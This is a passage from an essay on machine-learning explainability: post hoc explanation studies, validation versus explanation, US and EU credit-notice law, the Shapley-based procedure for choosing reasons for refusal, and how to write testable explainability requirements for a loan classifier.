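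That was an easy case, since people could see the snow and suspect it from the mistakes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on one of three artificial signals: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a classifier relied on a signal, they added it to pictures from other classes and required more than 85% of the predictions to switch.

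They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only predictions, while others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: a heatmap, scores for how much the classifier relied on concepts such as stripes, or the training pictures that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one group about possible false signals but did not warn the other.

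None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Among people who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals. In separate measurements without participants, heatmaps sometimes made it look as if a classifier relied on a false signal when it didn't.

A heatmap can only highlight something in the picture, so if a classifier relies on a hospital tag and the analyst looks at X-rays without one, the heatmaps may look much like those of a sound classifier. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise analysts to choose pictures that contain the suspected signal. But an analyst who already suspects the tag can paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is how the researchers checked their own classifiers. That test doesn't require a heatmap and gives a clearer answer. In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues also changed inputs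 to discover that a language model favoured loan applicants from minority religions.

The additive model in the pneumonia study has an advantage over a heatmap because it shows every term, including ones nobody thought to check. Doctors could scan all 56 terms and stop at the surprising ones. This seems a good reason to prefer readable models for finding unknown faults in tabular data. But the evidence is a case history from people who develop such models, not an experiment comparing doctors with and without the curves.

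An explanation can also reveal a fault without showing how to fix it. A heatmap may show that a classifier recognises trucks by their drivers, but not how to make the classifier use the truck itself. In *Pitfalls of Explainable ML*, Verma and Dickerson (2021) wrote from experience in industry that developers had no established procedure for using explanations to debug or monitor a model.

### Wrong records and appeals

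A classifier can be accurate on average and still deny someone because of a clerical error. Suppose 2% of people who have never missed a payment have a missed payment on their record by mistake. In the earlier example with two ethnic groups, 12% of the first group and 30% of the second have a short credit history but no missed payments. Because of these errors, the classifier would wrongly deny 2.4 people per 1,000 in the first group and 6 per 1,000 in the second. The lender's ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal these wrongful denials, because the lender never learns whether the people it denied would have repaid.

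Applicants who receive a letter giving the reasons for a denial know which entries to check. The lender could instead send them their whole record, which would work just as well with three entries but much less well with 130. The explanation has to be faithful. If the letter gave debt as the reason when the denial was based on another entry, applicants would check the wrong entry and find no error.

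Not every appeal requires an explanation of the decision. A loan officer can reconsider an application from scratch without knowing how the classifier decided, and the final draft of TS 12791 lists human oversight and redress among the measures to consider after deployment. But an applicant who objects to the criterion itself, for example because the lender ignores credit from other countries, has to know what the criterion is. Some laws also require lenders to give reasons, even if the specification does not.

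### When conditions change

A test shows how a classifier performed on past data. The final draft of TS 12791 warns of "drift", in which the relationships a model has learned change over time, and asks organisations to set criteria for repeating their checks.

Knowing a classifier's reasons can help the lender spot problems early. If the lender knows that the classifier relies on late fees, it can see that abolishing the fees will break the classifier. Otherwise, it may notice only when approvals jump or, much later, when more borrowers default. D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts kidney injury, and hospitals face a similar risk with it. Such a model may rely partly on the time of day when staff order blood tests, and a new ward routine could change those times without any change in the patients.

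Automatic monitoring offers some of the same protection. A program can raise an alarm when the late fees column suddenly contains only "no". But with hundreds of columns, many alarms will concern features the classifier hardly uses, and an explanation can help staff decide which ones are urgent. This use of explanations is plausible but has little evidence to support it. Verma and Dickerson's complaint about missing procedures also applies to monitoring.

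### Needs nobody wrote down

Doshi-Velez and Kim give the most general argument for going beyond a specification, which is that people need explanations when the problem statement is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. A lender that has tested its classifier on only 200 applicants is uncertain about the error rate, but it can calculate the size of that uncertainty. A hospital that overlooked how treatment affected its records can't calculate the resulting error, because the problem doesn't appear in its figures.

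They describe five situations in which a specification is likely to be incomplete:

- People want scientific knowledge, which nobody can fully define in advance.
- A system is too complex for anyone to list all the ways it could fail.
- People care about a kind of fairness that is too abstract to write down, or about a bias they haven't thought of.
- The system optimises a substitute for the real goal, such as lower cholesterol without regard to whether patients will keep taking the medicine.
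- Two goals conflict, and people can only settle the balance between them case by case.

The pneumonia model is an example of the fourth. It predicted the risk of death, as its developers had specified, but the hospital needed to know the risk of death *without* hospital treatment.

The argument is convincing about why accuracy and fairness tests can miss something important. But it doesn't show that people will notice the omission when they see an explanation, and participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study mostly didn't. The benefit may also be temporary. Once the hospital discovers the asthma problem, it can require that the model not predict lower risk for asthma patients, and check this with a simple test from then on. Explanations of this kind help most during development and after a major change, when the specification is most likely to have gaps.

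### The case for validation alone

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems don't need explanations, such as those that choose advertisements, sort post by postcode or prevent aircraft collisions. They consider explanations unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and tested the system enough in real use to trust it.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, applied this reasoning to medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to use both because experience and trials showed that patients benefited. London argues that medicine doesn't require an explanation of how a drug works, and that requiring one for an accurate system could deprive patients of better decisions.

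Explanations can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, since such heartbeats can precede sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound, but in a randomised trial in the late 1980s, more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo. Similarly, the reasons behind a classifier's decisions may look sensible even when the decisions are bad. The experiments on apartment prices also showed that seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes.

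This is a strong argument, but it depends on what counts as validation. A drug trial compares patients who are given the drug with patients who are not. The tests in TS 4213 compare a classifier's outputs with labels in existing data. The pneumonia network passed a test of this second kind, but it was never put through a trial. A trial in which hospitals acted on its predictions might have exposed the asthma problem, but only after patients had come to harm.

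Classifiers differ from drugs in two other ways. An aspirin tablet is the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a classifier may depend on local scanners, forms or routines, so a result from one hospital may not hold in another. Developers also retrain classifiers, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that a stress test result applies to the individual trained model, not to the method that produced it. By that standard, each retrained classifier needs new tests, as a new drug would.

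Validation also needs many cases to rule out rare failures. If a classifier makes no harmful mistakes in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of such mistakes is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a harmful mistake. If pregnant women made up 1% of pneumonia patients, a hospital system would need about 300,000 pneumonia patients to include 3,000 who were pregnant. The 14,199 patients in the pneumonia data would include only about 142. A doctor who reads the curve for pregnancy could question it immediately.

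Validation is strongest when the correct answers are known soon, mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, and conditions are stable or the tests are easy to repeat. Explanations matter more when past decisions shaped the records, when nobody learns what would have happened under a different decision, or when the people affected know facts that are missing from the classifier's input.

| Task | Stronger case | Main reason |
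|---|---|---|
| Sorting post by postcode | Validation | People notice mistakes quickly, and the task hardly changes |
| Filtering spam | Validation | Users correct mistakes every day, though developers must keep testing as spammers adapt |
| Deciding which pneumonia patients to admit | Explanation | The records reflect past treatment, and testing by trial and error could kill people |
| Approving loans | Explanation | The lender doesn't learn whether people it denied would have repaid, and applicants can spot errors in their records |
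| Detecting fractures on X-rays | Validation at each hospital | Experts can establish the right answer, and heatmaps are poor at revealing unknown shortcuts |

X-rays are the hardest case to judge. A classifier that relies on the type of scanner will pass a test at the hospital that supplied its training data, so the test has to use X-rays from the hospital where the classifier will be used. Staff at that hospital may also send the sickest patients to one particular scanner, and relying on the scanner would then give accurate results until they changed that practice. The hospital can guard against this by comparing accuracy separately for each scanner and testing again whenever it changes its equipment or routines.

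## How can explainability be written as a requirement and checked?

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Their letters to refused applicants, called adverse action notices, make a good test case because the duty to explain is old, detailed, and legally binding.

### What US law requires

Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. After a refusal, the lender must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender that states only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score doesn't comply.

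The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees the regulation. Its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds these details:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
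- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough.
- If a scoring system and a loan officer both assess an application, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

For the loan applicant with high debt (D), missed payments (M) and a short credit history (H), a letter that listed "missed payments; length of credit history" would probably comply, but it would not if the lender had used the postcode classifier.

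The interpretation allows several ways of choosing the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Both methods require a scorecard that gives each factor its own points. The loan classifier has no fixed number of points for missed payments, because their effect depends on the length of the credit history. Lenders may use other methods that give "substantially similar" results, but it is hard to show that results are similar to those of a method that can't be applied to the classifier.

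### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so means they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. A note added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) considered whether lenders that use AI may rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons are inaccurate.

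The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives three reasons: the bureau now issues guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it sees no strong reason for anyone to have relied on non-binding documents. The bureau describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

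The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it remains in force. Lenders can no longer point to an official statement on how the duty applies to opaque models, and the bureau may be less willing to act for applicants.

In April 2026, the CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B. According to its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", which had allowed claims against practices with unequal effects even without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues note that it left in place the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

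A lender is therefore less exposed to a federal claim over a 22-point gap in approval rates if short credit histories cause the gap, but it must still tell each applicant that credit history was a reason.

### The procedure from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way to choose the reasons when a model has interactions. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure. It has five steps:

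1. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the lender would approve.
3. Convert each predicted probability of default p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Divide the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the groups, using Shapley values.
5. Name the groups with the largest shares.

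Credit models often add up effects in log-odds before converting the total to a probability, so differences are usually simpler on that scale. The log-odds below treat the loan classifier's denial score as a probability of default.

| Features present | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| D | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| M | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| H | 0.15 | −1.73 |
| D, M | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| D, H | 0.40 | −0.41 |
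| M, H | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| D, M, H | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The reference applicant has none of the three features, so the difference to explain is 4.39. Debt adds 1.58 when it is added first, 1.53 after missed payments, 1.33 after short history and 0.81 after both. With the usual weights, debt's share is 1.58/3 + 1.53/6 + 1.33/6 + 0.81/3 = 1.27. The share is 1.61 for missed payments and 1.51 for short history.

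A letter with two reasons would correctly name missed payments and short history. A letter with three would add debt, which accounts for 29% of the total but never changes this classifier's decision. The procedure ranks the reasons but doesn't determine how many to list, so a lender that always lists four, the number the CFPB considers useful, would mislead this applicant.

Grouping features also affects the result. If the lender combines missed payments and short history into one "credit record" group, that group gets 3.20, slightly more than the total of 3.12 the two features get separately. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that lenders therefore can't generally get a group's share by adding up the output of standard Shapley software. It also points out that a large group share doesn't identify which fact in the group to name. An applicant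 told only "credit record" wouldn't know whether the reason was missed payments or a short history.

Grouping is still useful when features are strongly correlated, because switching them together creates fewer unrealistic applicants. It also leaves fewer combinations to score.

Nair and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. Their reference applicant was at the 75th percentile of every feature and had a 1.6% predicted chance of default. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4%, above the 25% limit. After grouping features, the procedure attributed 59% of the difference from the reference applicant to the age of the refused applicant's credit accounts and 36% to recent credit inquiries.

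These shares describe the distance to an excellent applicant, which was 3.24 in log-odds. A fall of only 0.22, about 7% of that distance, would have been enough for approval. The largest contributor to the whole distance may not be the easiest way to achieve that smaller fall.

### Which choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the notice rules justify two of the procedure's choices, the reference applicant and the way it divides joint effects.

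They argue that the rules favour a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the two methods in the official interpretation uses people who only just passed. Congress also wanted notices to show applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues' procedure permits such a reference, although their illustration doesn't use one. The law doesn't require one, since the other method uses the average for all applicants.

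In the loan example, this choice determines whether debt appears. Each of the two approved applicants closest to the line has high debt and one of the other marks.

| Reference applicant | Debt | Missed payments | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks (score 0.10) | 1.27 | 1.61 | 1.51 |
| Debt and missed payments (0.45) | 0 | 0 | 2.40 |
| Debt and short history (0.40) | 0 | 2.60 | 0 |
| Average of the two near the line | 0 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

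Comparing with a single reference near the line identifies only one of the two marks, because that reference already has the other. Averaging over both references identifies both marks and drops debt. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* also averages over several passing applicants. It cautions that shares which add up exactly to the difference don't prove that the lender chose suitable references.

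There is still no agreed way to divide a joint effect among the facts that produce it. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting facts, so a letter that gives two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting fact would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either fact in the letter. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

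Ranking each fact by the effect of removing it alone doesn't fully solve the problem. If either of two facts is enough to trigger the same penalty and the applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't define "principal" precisely enough to settle such cases, so the lender has to choose a meaning and defend it.

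### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A credit agency, as well as a lender, may therefore have to provide this information.

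The Court explained what "meaningful" requires in Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

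This seems to require more than US law does. A lender can satisfy Regulation B by giving "length of credit history" as a reason, without telling the applicant how it used that fact.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for a lender to interpret its output, and to describe in the instructions any features that help explain that output. Article 86 requires the lender to give the applicant a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. The GDPR's rule covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, so Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the decision with a classifier's help.

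The GDPR duties have applied since 2018, but the AI Act's dates are less settled. Under the version adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as credit scoring, these requirements would apply from 2 December 2027 at the latest. The proposed postponement did not cover the chapter containing Article 86. Article 113 sets the dates, so lenders can confirm them in its current text.

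None of these laws sets a measure of faithfulness or a pass mark, so a lender that wants a supplier to meet a standard of faithfulness has to write both into the specification.

### A requirement that someone can test

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds its general requirement from much the same elements as Chazette and colleagues' definition: a target group, a context and a thing to be explained. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) adds that a requirement should state the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for verifying it. Its guideline also recommends covering one condition at a time and avoiding words such as "appropriate" and "user-friendly".

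One requirement from their study was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were difficult, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they had worked. A practitioner had written it with a tool that used a language model to draft requirements and check them against the guideline. In a test with six practitioners, the tool cut average writing time from 111 to 85 seconds, but 18 developers rated the requirements written with it about the same as those written by hand.

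There is little established practice for writing and checking explainability requirements. In *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026) report that research has focused more on finding out what explanations people need than on writing the requirements down and validating them.

For the loan classifier, the audience could be adults whose applications the lender has refused, reading the letter at home without help. The decision to be explained is the refusal of the reader's application by the version of the classifier in use. The letter to the applicant with all three marks might read: "We refused your application because your record shows both missed payments and a short credit history. If only one of these had applied, we would have approved it."

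| Requirement | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| E1. Each letter gives no more than four facts as reasons, in terms the lender has defined | Inspect the letters | No exceptions |
| E2. The letter gives as reasons all the facts whose removal alone would have led to approval, and no others | Remove each fact in turn and rerun the classifier in use | No exceptions |
| E3. Readers can tell which changes would have led to approval | 200 people from the audience read a letter and answer one question about each of the three facts | 150 people answer all three correctly, and the share is at least 20 points higher than in a control group whose letter gives no reasons |
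| E4. E2 and E3 hold for every protected group | Repeat both checks for each group | The same pass marks |
| E5. The evidence stays current | Repeat E2 after any change to the classifier or its inputs, and E3 after any change to the wording | Before the change goes live |

E2 is easy to check here because the classifier refuses only two kinds of applicant: those with missed payments and a short history, and those who also have debt. Testing every mark on both kinds takes five reruns. For a classifier with thirty features, the lender would need to test a sample instead, of about 3,000 letters if it wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. The pass threshold must be strict because, as shown earlier, even reasons chosen at random can have a high success rate.

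The meaning of E2 should be settled before anyone tests it, because two testable versions can produce different letters. Suppose the lender lowers the threshold to 0.42. For the applicant with all three marks, removing the missed payments is then the only single change that leads to approval, though removing debt and short history together would also work. Under E2 as written, the letter would mention neither debt nor short history, although a regulator might consider short history a principal reason. A lender could instead require the letter to give every fact that belongs to some set of changes that leads to approval only when all of them are made. The letter would then include all three marks.

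The pass mark for E3 is 75%, or 150 correct readers out of 200, although the lender's target might be 80%. If the pass mark were 160, a letter that 80% of applicants understand would fail nearly half the time by chance. With a pass mark of 150, it would fail about 3% of the time, and a letter that only 70% understand would reach the mark about 7% of the time. The control group shows how many people would answer correctly without being given any reasons.

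E4 needs larger samples if the lender also wants to compare groups with each other. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points. Reliably detecting a gap between 80% and 75% would take about 1,100 people per group. E4 doesn't replace tests of approval and error rates.

### When the requirement conflicts with something else

Suppose a supplier offers the lender an opaque classifier with 30 features that is one percentage point more accurate. For 6% of the people it refuses, no single change would lead to approval, so E2 leaves their letters without reasons. The lender could reject the classifier, let those letters describe combinations of changes, or have an officer decide those cases, who would then have to give their own reasons.

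Restricting a model can sometimes avoid the conflict. Nair and colleagues argue that a credit model should never lower its estimate of someone's risk because they have more late payments, since nobody could sensibly explain such a decision. They trained one neural network with constraints of this kind and one without. The constrained network did slightly better on their simulated test data (AUC of 0.797 versus 0.787), though this is weak evidence about real lending.

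Explainability requirements can also conflict with privacy. On a joint application, a letter about missed payments may reveal one partner's record to the other. E4 requires information about people's ethnicity or sex, and Regulation B limits when lenders may collect it. The lender can reduce this conflict by running E3 with paid volunteers who state their own group. It needs no group data for E2 if it tests every possible input, because the test then covers applicants from every group.

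In *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities*, Groen, Deters and colleagues suggest recording the links between explainability and privacy needs as dependencies. Anyone who changes the letter to make it clearer would then see that they must also check what it discloses.

The lender's rule is harder to keep secret, because two sentences in the sample letter reveal all of it. A US lender can disclose less, because it only has to name the factors. In the EU, under the judgment in C-203/22, a company that calls its method a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A specification for both markets could require a file for regulators containing the full rule and a separate letter for each market.

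The lender should write down how it resolved each conflict, using figures from its own tests. For the more accurate classifier, the record might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict | E2 against one percentage point of accuracy |
| Options tested | Keep the current classifier; use the new one and describe combinations; use the new one and send 6% of refusals to an officer |
| Choice | Use the new classifier and send 6% of refusals to an officer |
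| Reason | It keeps most of the gain in accuracy, and every applicant still gets specific reasons |
| Who bears the cost | Applicants in the 6%, who wait longer; the lender records how many come from each group where the law allows |
| Approved by | The head of lending and the compliance officer, with the date |
| Review | After retraining, after a change in the law, or if the share sent to an officer exceeds 8% |
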